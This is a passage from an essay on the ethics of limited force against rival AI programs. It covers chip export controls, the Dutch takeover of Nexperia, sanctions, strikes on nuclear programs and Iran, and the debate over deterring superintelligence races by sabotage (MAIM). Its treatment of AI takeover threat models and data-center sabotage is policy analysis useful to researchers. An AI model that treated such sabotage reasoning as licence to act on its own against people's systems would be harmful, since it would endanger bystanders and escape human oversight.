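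Current American rules mostly stop short of this. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US agency that runs export controls, told exporters that they need a license to supply advanced chips to companies with Chinese parents, even if those companies are outside China. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes in *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026) that legitimate data centers could keep using and servicing chips they already had.

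The distinction between withholding and taking can still become less clear over time. When the United States puts a company on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, American firms need a license to sell it anything, and officials usually refuse. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, points out that such companies also struggle to get spare parts and updates for equipment they already run. If the seller never promised to keep supplying parts, it has taken nothing, but the buyer's machines will eventually stop working.

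### The takeover at Nexperia

The most prominent recent case of a state taking control of a foreign-owned chip firm involved Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. Nexperia makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics, not AI chips. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

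On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) explains that he could block or reverse Nexperia's decisions while normal production continued. The company could not change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). In October, at the request of some of Nexperia's board members, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and transferred all but one of the company's shares to a trustee.

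The two sides disagree about the reasons. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) accuses the suspended chief executive of improperly moving technology, money and knowledge abroad, and denies that the government had any part in the court's decision. DutchNews.nl (2025) reports Karremans as saying that Nexperia's remaining European chip production would soon have disappeared if he had not acted. Wingtech complains of "expropriation" and discrimination against Chinese investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). American policy also played a part. The United States had already blacklisted Wingtech, and on the day Karremans acted it published a rule extending the blacklist to subsidiaries. It later suspended that rule for a year.

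China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory there. Nexperia's European plants make only semi-finished chips, which mostly go to China for further processing, so carmakers ran short of chips and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. Beijing lifted the ban in November as part of a trade truce with Washington, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. On November 19, Karremans suspended his order as a "show of goodwill".

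The order lasted seven weeks, but the dispute was still going on a year later. Reuters' *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into mismanagement and kept Zhang suspended. Wingtech sued in the Chinese city of Dongguan, demanding 8 billion yuan and the return of control. The court there froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. By then the court-appointed officials running Nexperia considered its Chinese subsidiaries effectively separate from the rest of the company. Wingtech's revenue had fallen 93 percent in the first nine months of the year.

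The takeover involved no violence, and Wingtech had a hearing before judges, which the victim of a covert operation never gets. It was still a serious seizure, because Wingtech remains the owner on paper but has lost most of what makes owning a company worthwhile. Taking a company without destroying it is also harder to reverse than it looks, since a minister can withdraw an order in a day but cannot put a divided company back together. And much of the harm fell on carmakers and their workers, who had no part in the dispute. The probability-of-escalation test in jus ad vim would miss these harms, because it measures only the risk of war. A state considering taking over a rival's AI chip firm would have to count them under proportionality.

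### When sanctions resemble a siege

Economic coercion can do far more harm than the Nexperia takeover did. In *A Peaceful, Silent, Deadly Remedy* (1999), the American philosopher Joy Gordon compares broad trade sanctions to a siege. When an army cuts off a city's food, the children, the old and the sick starve first, and the rulers and soldiers go hungry last because they control the remaining food. Gordon argues that sanctions on a whole economy work the same way and so violate the principle of discrimination.

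Gordon argues that defenders of broad sanctions cannot justify civilian suffering as a side effect under the doctrine of double effect, because the sanctions work through that suffering. Hardship among the population is supposed to make the government give in. Her main example was Iraq in the 1990s. She later described how American officials held up water tankers for Iraq because the tankers could have carried chemical weapons.

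A ban on advanced chips denies a program one of its main components, and would do so even if the public never noticed, so Gordon's objection to using civilians as a means mostly fails against it. The story of the water tankers is more relevant, because AI chips, like the tankers, have both peaceful and dangerous uses. A hospital that wants a few chips to read scans is in the position of the Iraqi who wanted clean water, though it has much less at stake.

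The largest death estimate in this debate comes from a 2025 article in *The Lancet Global Health* by Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot. They compared death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021, in years with and without sanctions. They estimate that sanctions imposed without the UN are associated with about 564,000 deaths a year (95 percent confidence interval 368,000 to 761,000), roughly as many as armed conflict causes. Children under five accounted for about half of the deaths. Rodríguez and his colleagues found no clear effect for UN sanctions.

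Such estimates are difficult because governments tend to sanction countries that already have a war, a brutal regime or a collapsing economy, any of which can cause deaths on its own. Rodríguez and colleagues used several statistical methods to separate the effect of sanctions from these other causes, including one that checks whether deaths rose before the sanctions began. None of these methods can rule out every hidden cause, and some poor countries keep such bad records that their death rates are themselves estimates.

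Even if the estimate is exactly right, we can infer little from it about the harm of cutting off chips. Sanctions can kill by reducing a government's income, so that it spends less on clinics and clean water, and by making food and medicine harder to import. A Chinese laboratory that cannot buy Nvidia's best processors trains a weaker model, or trains it later, but no one loses access to vaccines as a result. The estimate would become relevant if a state tried to stop an AI program by cutting its host country off from foreign banks or power equipment.

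In *The Alternatives to War* (2018), James Pattison rejects the assumption that a measure must be acceptable because it isn't war. He assesses sanctions, diplomatic criticism, arms embargoes and other alternatives on their merits, and concludes that sanctions can be justified even though they harm innocent people, if the other options are worse. Elsewhere he treats last resort as a presumption. A government should normally try the alternatives first because war usually does more harm, but it need not try one that would clearly do more harm than war. By the same reasoning, a government would not have to try sanctions that would impoverish a country before disabling one laboratory there.

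Cécile Fabre sets a strict standard for espionage, but in *Economic Statecraft* (2018) she defends some sanctions as a means of protecting human rights, while acknowledging that they interfere with people's freedom to trade. A chip ban meant to stop developers from losing control of a dangerous system could be justified on this ground, because the system would threaten people's lives, but it would be harder to justify a ban meant to preserve an industry's lead this way.

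Michael Gross and Tamar Meisels, who edited *Soft War* (2017), complain that just war theory has focused on killing and maiming and neglected unarmed tactics, including sanctions, propaganda and much cyber activity. Gross has also argued that civilians who contribute to a war effort can be liable to lesser harms, such as losing property, without being liable to be killed. On that view, investors in a reckless AI company could be legitimate targets of an asset freeze, even though bombing their offices would be wrong. His argument supports narrow measures against people who bear some responsibility, but not measures that make everyone in their country poorer.

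### American chip controls since 2019

The United States began restricting sales of chipmaking equipment to China in 2019 and added advanced AI chips in 2022 (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). It tightened the chip controls in each of the next three years. In January 2025 the Biden administration also capped chip exports to most other countries, but the Trump administration soon dropped the caps.

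A year later, the government loosened the controls on China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, officials review license applications for chips as powerful as the H200 case by case instead of normally refusing them. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.

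Chinese companies that could not buy American chips had been renting them in other countries' data centers. On November 16, 2026, the government responded to this additional loophole with a rule that requires foreign data centers serving companies from China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries to identify the end users. The rule also requires new licenses for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Officials fear that chips sold to these countries will be sent on to China. Sellers with deals under way have 90 days to get the licenses, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). A week after issuing the rule, the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six firms it considers Megaspeed's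 affiliates.

The rule still works only by withholding, but it also burdens third parties. A Malaysian data center that has broken no law may lose customers because the US government distrusts those customers. This burden is modest compared with a blackout or a fire, and a government with a serious safety concern could justify it.

In January, the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it was acting on the need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority," and two of the main conditions it set protect American buyers from shortages. The timing of controls also depends on trade diplomacy. When critics asked why the Commerce Department had taken so long to act against Megaspeed, Trump suggested that its secretary might have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China.

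### Have the controls held Chinese AI back?

China's best AI models are probably behind America's, though not by much. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that they were behind by "several months or more". Later estimates are similar. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. In December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. These comparisons leave out models that the leading laboratories have not released.

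Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls, because Chinese laboratories also have less money. Chan notes that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. But Egan quotes the head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, as saying that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

A rough calculation suggests that Chinese laboratories are much closer behind than a shortage of chips alone would leave them. Egan reports that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. A laboratory with k times as much computing power as another should therefore lead by about 8 × log₂(k) months, which is 16 months for a fourfold advantage and two years for an eightfold one. Chan attributes the smaller actual gap to more efficient methods, smuggled chips, computing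 power rented abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

The controls have also given China a strong reason to make its own chips. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but Chinese companies had 41 percent by 2025. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. Chinese chips are still considerably worse one for one, and the ban on the most advanced chipmaking machines keeps production low. Chan concludes that export controls slow China in the near term but are unlikely to stop it, and may speed up its chip industry in the longer run.

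Refusing to sell chips puts pressure on a rival only while the rival still needs to buy them. If a state uses up that leverage to keep a commercial lead of a few months, it may have no peaceful means left when a dangerous program appears, and sabotage will look more like a last resort than it needed to.

### Before jus ad vim, or under it?

Refusing to sell chips, confiscating contraband at home, and checking a chip's location with the buyer's knowledge are peaceful measures. Under jus ad vim, the principle of last resort requires a state to try such measures before it uses limited force. The state need not wait until they have failed completely, but it must have applied them seriously to the program it calls intolerable. Suppose the American government licensed the sale of 100,000 H200s to a Chinese laboratory and then sabotaged the data center that housed them. It couldn't honestly call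 the sabotage a last resort, because it could have refused the license.

Boarding a foreign ship without consent falls under jus ad vim because it threatens lives, even if nobody dies. Secretly disabling chips that the target owns also falls under it, since this differs from other sabotage only in method. Asset freezes and company takeovers are harder to classify. They take property without violence, so the tests for force fit them badly, but they still need justification. A fair procedure would let the owners see and challenge the evidence, and would compensate them if the government was wrong. A state should normally try such measures before sabotage if they would do less harm.

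Even withholding goods can lead to war. In the summer of 1941, the United States tried to stop Japan's expansion in Asia by freezing its assets and cutting off its oil, most of which came from America. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Japan had no right to American oil, and the embargo did not justify the attack, but a government that withholds something its rival considers vital has to plan for a violent response.

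## Does limited force work, and does it stay limited?

Walzer, Brunstetter and Braun would let states use limited force more readily than war because they expect it to do some good without starting a war. History provides a partial test of both expectations. No state is publicly known to have attacked another's AI program to stop it. But states have been attacking nuclear programs since the Second World War, mostly because they feared what those programs would make possible later.

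### Attacks on nuclear programs

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009) examines the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. It found little evidence that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other government might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively, and they would accept serious consequences to stop its nuclear program. This supports MAIM as a forecast, because a government that expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence would be very frightened.

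Attacks on nuclear programs have had mixed results. Fuhrmann and Kreps studied 16 of them, from 1942 to 2007, and found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's program, but only modestly. Wartime attacks did worse, because bombs missed or the attackers didn't know where the important sites were. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann describes how Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs in November 1943 on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear program, setting production back by a few months. In the 1991 Gulf War, some Iraqi sites escaped damage partly because the Americans didn't know they existed or where they were.

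Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007 went much better for the attacker. North Korea had helped build the reactor, which was not yet running. President Bush had turned down an Israeli request to bomb it because he expected "severe blowback." Israel then bombed it alone, few leaders complained, and Syria bulldozed the ruins. No war followed, so a government can also overestimate the risk of escalation.

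*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, on Iraq's Osirak reactor and Syria's al-Kibar. Each country had concentrated its program in one place, and neither was close to having a bomb. These cases suggest that attacks have worked best long before the threat was imminent, which is also when they are hardest to justify. An attack on an AI program might similarly work best while the program still depends on one data center, but at that stage the attacker would have little evidence that the program was dangerous.

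These two strikes did not lead to war, but that offers limited reassurance, because governments called off several riskier ones. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved plans to attack Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India abandoned the raid at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the raid would quite possibly have led to war. The likely military consequences also helped dissuade the United States from attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994.

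These cases seem to conflict with the finding that fear of retaliation doesn't deter attackers. Perhaps that fear makes little difference in most cases but a large one when the target could start a major war, as China and the United States each could. Both also have nuclear weapons, and there is almost no precedent for attacking a nuclear-armed state's nuclear facilities. The nearest case is from 1991, when Iraq, already at war with a large coalition, fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant. They landed nowhere near it.

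### Osirak and the program that followed

Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor substantially delayed an Iraqi bomb, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Advocates of preventive strikes have long cited the raid as a success.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which uses Iraqi sources that became available later, goes further. It concludes that the raid triggered a secret nuclear weapons program where none had existed. The raid also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The program was grossly inefficient, yet within a decade Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb, before the Gulf War interrupted the work.

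Iraq's intentions before the raid were not entirely peaceful. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief for International Security, Braut-Hegghammer explains that the reactor was meant to give Iraqi scientists the know-how they would need if Iraq ever obtained a second reactor that was better at making plutonium and closed to inspectors. Israel was therefore right that Iraq was keeping open the option of building nuclear weapons, but its attack helped lead Iraq to decide to build them.

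We can't know what Iraq would have done without the raid. It was fighting Iran and might have started a weapons program anyway. The raid also had a real benefit, because France, Iraq's main supplier, refused to help its nuclear program afterwards. Still, Braut-Hegghammer's account is strong evidence against measuring success by the damage to the building.

She suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's program is. A state that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding costs too much, and may struggle to find new suppliers. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and the attack gives it a stronger motive to do so. For states in between, the results are mixed. This hypothesis rests on a handful of cases, but it is plausible.

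The American and Chinese AI programs are both advanced in this sense. Lost chips are hard to replace, so an attack might delay these programs longer than it would delay an advanced nuclear program, but it might still have the effect Braut-Hegghammer describes in Iraq. If foreign missiles or saboteurs wrecked a large American data center, Washington might turn the country's AI development, which is now mostly commercial, into a secret military project with far more money and less concern for safety.

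### Iran after June 2025

On June 13, 2025, Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign against Iran, which the United States joined. It destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the Isfahan plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspection agency, the day before the bombing began. Inspectors had planned to visit on June 13, but the bombing prevented it. Seventeen months later they still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

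Fuhrmann and Kreps argued in 2012 that bombing Iran was unlikely to work, because its program was spread over many sites, some possibly secret, and its experts could rebuild it. They underestimated how much the bombs would destroy, but they were right to worry about secret sites.

The bombing also left the attackers knowing much less about what remained of Iran's nuclear program. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade and enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not been able to verify it since the bombing. In November 2026, Iran refused to discuss inspections while President Trump was threatening further attacks, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By then, the United States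 was offering rewards of up to $20 million for information about the program. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling," according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The accusation may be fair, but a government that expects more bombing has a clear reason not to show inspectors what survived.

The peace lasted eight months, until February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at American allies in the region and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route. The war has killed thousands of people and caused a worldwide fuel crisis, and repeated ceasefires had not ended it by early December. Nuclear sites also came under attack again, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps'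 towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News).

The 2025 strikes did not settle the question of Iran's nuclear program. Trump declared the program "obliterated", then told Congress in February 2026 that Iran had restarted it. But the strikes alone don't explain the 2026 war, because Washington's stated reasons for it also included regime change and Iran's massacre of protesters.

The escalation test should extend beyond the first ceasefire, because anyone who applied it in July 2025 would have concluded that the operation had stayed limited. The attackers should also have asked what they would do if, within a year, they could no longer tell whether the program had recovered.

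### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

The war also brought drone strikes on three Amazon data centers in early March 2026, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

According to Amazon's account, quoted in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Iranian drones damaged the company's data centers and disrupted their power, and in some places the water used to fight fires ruined more equipment. In September, Amazon gave up trying to recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers affected in the UAE had already restarted elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy.

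A few drones can put a large data center out of action for more than six months. Any firm that kept its only records in a building that was hit lost them permanently, even though it had no part in the war.

The strikes on Amazon's data centers happened during a war, so they aren't evidence of whether attacking a data center would start one. The UAE is considering underground data centers in response to the danger, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Braut-Hegghammer warns that strikes drive nuclear programs underground, and data centers may also move underground where that is feasible.

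### Do cyberattacks lead to war?

The evidence on cyberattacks is more encouraging. In survey experiments published in 2019, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider had Americans read about an attack on their country by cyber, conventional or nuclear means. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack, even when it did the same harm as the other kinds of attack. Kreps and Schneider call this a firebreak, after the cleared strip of land that stops a forest fire from spreading.

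Schneider found similar caution in war games at the US Naval War College. Players hesitated to launch cyberattacks because they feared escalation, but they also tended to hold back when an opponent launched one.

Real governments have mostly behaved the same way. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness examined 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011 and found about 110 cyber incidents, involving only 20 of the pairs. Most of the incidents were minor. Even after Stuxnet, Iran did not retaliate with conventional force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an air strike, and the United States carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers instead. But in May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers, although the two sides were already exchanging heavy fire.

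This is good evidence that people see hacking and bombing differently, and that a cyberattack which costs money or embarrasses a government seldom leads to war. It is much weaker evidence of how a great power would respond to sabotage of a program it considers vital to its future. Survey respondents don't face the consequences of their answers, and leaders have advisers, domestic rivals and more information. States also choose attacks they think they can get away with, so the riskiest ones are missing from the data, as they are from the record of strikes on nuclear programs.

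Even if none of 110 incidents led to war, the risk could still be one war in every forty attacks. If each incident carried the same independent risk p, the chance of seeing no war would be (1 − p)^110, which falls below 5 percent only when p is above about 2.7 percent. Applying this estimate to sabotage of a leading AI laboratory also assumes that such sabotage is no more provocative than the average hack, which is very unlikely.

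War games about AI can explore the higher stakes directly, but few have published results. RAND's AGI exercises can uncover options and gaps in planning. In another game, *Intelligence Rising*, players run governments and companies that are racing to develop AI. After 43 sessions, its organizers reported in 2024 that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. That is a useful warning about races, but it may partly reflect the rules the organizers wrote, and such a game can't be used to estimate the probability of war.

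### The dispute over MAIM

Researchers at RAND, MIRI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have questioned whether MAIM would work. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) summarizes and answers their objections.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat of attack gives a rival enough reason to halt its AI program. A rival that halts loses its program, just as it would in an attack, so it may as well continue and hope the program survives. David Abecassis of MIRI agrees that sabotage wouldn't harm a determined rival enough to deter it.

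Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against such a rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might choose less dangerous methods if the threats were tied to the most dangerous ones. If it protected its data centers and refused to negotiate, they say, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions.

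The point about money is fair, but a rival's defenses are poor evidence of its intentions. A developer might protect its data centers because it plans to dominate the world, or because other states have said they may sabotage them. Iran has kept inspectors away from its bombed sites while facing threats of more bombing, and the lack of access alone doesn't show whether it is building a weapon.

Critics also object that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja name one trigger, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. Abecassis thinks this might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say it would take months to years, and that inspections could allow earlier limits.

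They add that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has tested the threshold. Delaney similarly points out that NATO countries have never specified exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before they shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they never would shoot one down.

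These comparisons help MAIM less than they seem to. A pilot who enters foreign airspace or a hacker who attacks a power grid knows the act is hostile, but a company that buys more chips or lets its AI write more of the code is doing ordinary business and may cross a vague line without realizing it. Delaney suggests, as do Hendrycks and Khoja, that small early attacks could show the rival where the line is. That would work only if the rival recognized them as a message, so the attacks could not be very secret.

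Poor visibility is a related problem. Rehman and colleagues worry that a state with bad intelligence will attack too early, and Jason Ross Arnold adds that sudden advances could catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has these dangers, with or without MAIM. They are right that MAIM doesn't create the uncertainty, but a policy of attacking suspicious programs makes a mistake more dangerous, because a government that misreads its rival may then attack it. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect deterrence to lead states towards inspections, but in Iran force has so far had the opposite effect.

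Analysts disagree about whether the targets will stay easy to hit. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centers are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that defending them would take time and money that a developer needs to stay competitive. Delaney thinks the United States might still continue training in protected underground sites or spread it over many places. He notes that if MAIM is a good idea, governments should deliberately leave AI projects less secure than they could be. It would be hard to persuade a company worried about theft, or a country whose data centers have just been hit by drones, to accept that.

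Peter Wildeford and Delaney also compare MAIM unfavorably with nuclear deterrence, in which a victim can usually identify its attacker and reliably hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither, because it works by preventing a rival from getting superintelligence, not by punishing an attack. This is a good answer about how the threat is supposed to work, but it doesn't settle what the victim would do after an attack. Delaney points out that AI is closely tied to a country's economic and military power, so an attack may look more aggressive than the attacker intended. Hendrycks and Khoja think that rational states will escalate anyway unless they cooperate, and that agreed steps and inspections would reduce the danger.

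In September 2025, proponents of MAIM likened it to the "ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". Five months later the United States was at war with Iran. The comparison isn't exact, since Iran could not threaten an American program in return. Two nuclear powers might be more careful with each other, but a war between them would be much worse.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to slow AI development. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and multiplies three probabilities.

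He first estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or that China would stop being a great power. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did so, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

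0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney says he treats the three premises as largely independent, but he doesn't need that assumption to multiply their probabilities. His second and third figures are probabilities given that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying the three figures gives the chance that every step happens.

The remaining 75 percent covers three outcomes. There is a 30 percent chance that China doesn't expect to be disempowered, and a 28 percent chance (0.7 × 0.4) that it does but never carries out an effective attack. The most worrying outcome, at 17 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), is that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. That need not mean war, since the United States might simply rebuild at better-protected sites. But on Delaney's figures, the United States would defy two out of every five effective sabotage campaigns, and an attacker that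 had to show war was unlikely would need to explain convincingly what would happen in those cases.

The three figures are one researcher's judgments, and the result is sensitive to them. It would be 39 percent if each figure were ten percentage points higher, and 15 percent if each were ten points lower. The calculation may also undercount pure deterrence, because its second step requires actual attacks. MAIM would also have worked if the United States slowed down merely because it expected sabotage.

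Delaney thinks that whether a working MAIM would be good depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much having extra time would help researchers make AI safe, and how one compares a future shared with China to one dominated by the United States.

### A break-even calculation

The argument for sabotaging an AI program often rests on comparing a small chance of an enormous disaster with some chance of war. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the conclusion depends on the numbers chosen.

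Suppose a rival's AI program has a 2 percent chance of killing a billion people, and an operation would cut that chance to 1.4 percent. The operation would save an expected 0.006 × 1 billion, or 6 million, lives. Suppose also that a war started by the operation would kill 50 million people. The operation would then do more harm than good if it raised the chance of war by more than 6/50, or 12 percentage points.

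Many operations would achieve less than that. If this one cuts the risk by only one twentieth, from 2 percent to 1.9 percent, it saves an expected 1 million lives and the limit falls to 2 percent. The table also includes a war that kills 500 million people, as a nuclear war between great powers might.

| Cut in the AI risk | Expected lives saved | Limit on added chance of war, 50 million deaths | Limit on added chance of war, 500 million deaths |
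|---|---|---|---|
| Three tenths | 6 million | 12% | 1.2% |
| One twentieth | 1 million | 2% | 0.2% |

Nobody can estimate the chance of war precisely enough to use the lower limits. Even if none of 110 cyber incidents had led to war, that record would not rule out a risk of 2.7 percent, which is above three of the four limits in the table.

A larger disaster makes the attack easier to justify. If the AI would kill all eight billion people, the first operation saves 48 million expected lives and the limit rises to 96 percent. The attacker could then be almost certain of starting a war that kills 50 million people and still claim to do more good than harm. Counting future generations would raise the figure further. Officials therefore need strong evidence for the 2 percent before they rely on such a calculation.

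The calculation also assumes that the operation can only reduce the danger from AI, but Osirak suggests that it could also increase it. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the operation cuts the risk by three tenths and a 30 percent chance that it backfires and raises the risk by the same amount. The expected saving drops from 6 million lives to 2.4 million, and the limit on the acceptable added risk of war drops from 12 percent to 4.8 percent. If backfiring is as likely as success, the expected saving is zero and no added risk of war is acceptable.

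A delay reduces the risk only if somebody uses the time well. The calculation also leaves out the alternatives. If negotiation would reduce the risk by a quarter with almost no chance of war, sabotage has to be judged by how much further it would reduce the risk.

Finally, the calculation counts every death in the war equally, whether the person was building the dangerous system, trying to make it safe, or had never heard of it. McMahan would say that most of them had done nothing to lose their right not to be killed. A government that accepts a 12 percent chance of killing them needs a stronger justification than a slightly lower expected death toll.

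## Does a lower threshold make low-level conflict permanent?

A government may find that one act of sabotage would do more good than harm, but governments that use limited force usually use it more than once. The United States has been striking targets in Somalia since George W. Bush was president, and it launched at least 104 airstrikes there in the first eleven months of 2026. Critics of *jus ad vim* fear that easier tests for limited force encourage this kind of small conflict that never ends.

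Christian Enemark, who teaches international relations at the University of Southampton, called this condition *vis perpetua*, or perpetual force, in *Drones, Risk, and Perpetual Force* (2014). The term describes an intention more than a length of time. A campaign to keep a militia weak is perpetual force because no event would complete it, whereas a five-year campaign to drive the militia out of a town ends when the militia leaves.

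### How cheap force becomes permanent

The critics argue that limited force can become a habit. In their view, it is easier than resolving the underlying dispute and it relieves the immediate problem, so a state puts off the harder work. Because the dispute remains, the problem returns and the state uses force again, until it does so routinely and with little thought. Other people suffer the side effects.

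Drone operators work far from danger, so a government that relies on drones need not worry about its own soldiers dying. Enemark thinks this removes much of the "friction" that would otherwise end a campaign. The danger passes instead to the civilians who live near the targets.

Samuel Moyn, a historian and law professor at Yale, argues that humane rules also weaken resistance to war. His book *Humane* (2021) contends that the United States has made its wars less brutal and, partly for that reason, endless. In The Nation's interview *The Problem With Making War "Humane"*, Moyn credits the idea to Leo Tolstoy, who worried that rules to reduce suffering in war would entrench war itself. Moyn compares two American scandals. News of the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, which came out in 1969, strengthened a huge antiwar movement that already existed. After the 2004 revelations about Abu Ghraib prison,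 Americans turned against the torture of prisoners, and the wars went on without it.

In 2013 President Obama said that American forces would not strike outside war zones without "near-certainty" that they would kill or injure no civilians. This standard was stricter than the law of war, but according to Braun, Moyn calls it "cosmetic prettification" because it made an expanding campaign easier to accept. An activist who interrupted Obama's speech asked for more humane uses of force, not an end to the war. Moyn takes this as a sign that even the critics had turned from whether to fight to how to fight.

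One heckler is weak evidence for Moyn's claim. In *Humane*, a review of his book, the historian Mary Dudziak (2022) finds that he doesn't really show how humane rules keep wars going. She compares Americans to meat eaters, who stopped thinking about slaughter mainly because butchers moved it out of their neighborhoods, not because of rules about cruelty. Americans likewise ignore wars that happen far away. If she is right, making drone strikes more brutal would not end them, and keeping them visible would do more good. Covert sabotage would worry both Moyn and Dudziak, because it kills few people and the public doesn't see it.

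Limited force also tends to contain a threat without ending it. In *The enduring problem of 'grey' drone violence*, Enemark (2021) describes American "signature strikes", which target people whose behavior fits a pattern, such as transporting weapons, even if their names are unknown. The strikes aim to disrupt militants continually, since militants who must hide have less time to recruit and plan, but this works only while the drones are overhead. The list of targets may never run out, because the strikes may create new enemies and informants can invent threats to settle private feuds.

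Repeated strikes can make bystander deaths predictable even when each strike is unlikely to cause any. In 2016 the US government reported that it had carried out 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities in seven years, killing between 64 and 116 non-combatants. Outside groups gave much higher figures. Suppose officials are 95 percent sure before each strike that it will kill no bystanders. Over 473 strikes, they should still expect about 24 to kill somebody. They know some of these deaths will happen, even though they intend none of them. Enemark calls such a campaign "eventually" indiscriminate, and thinks it negligent to continue without constantly trying to make fewer mistakes.

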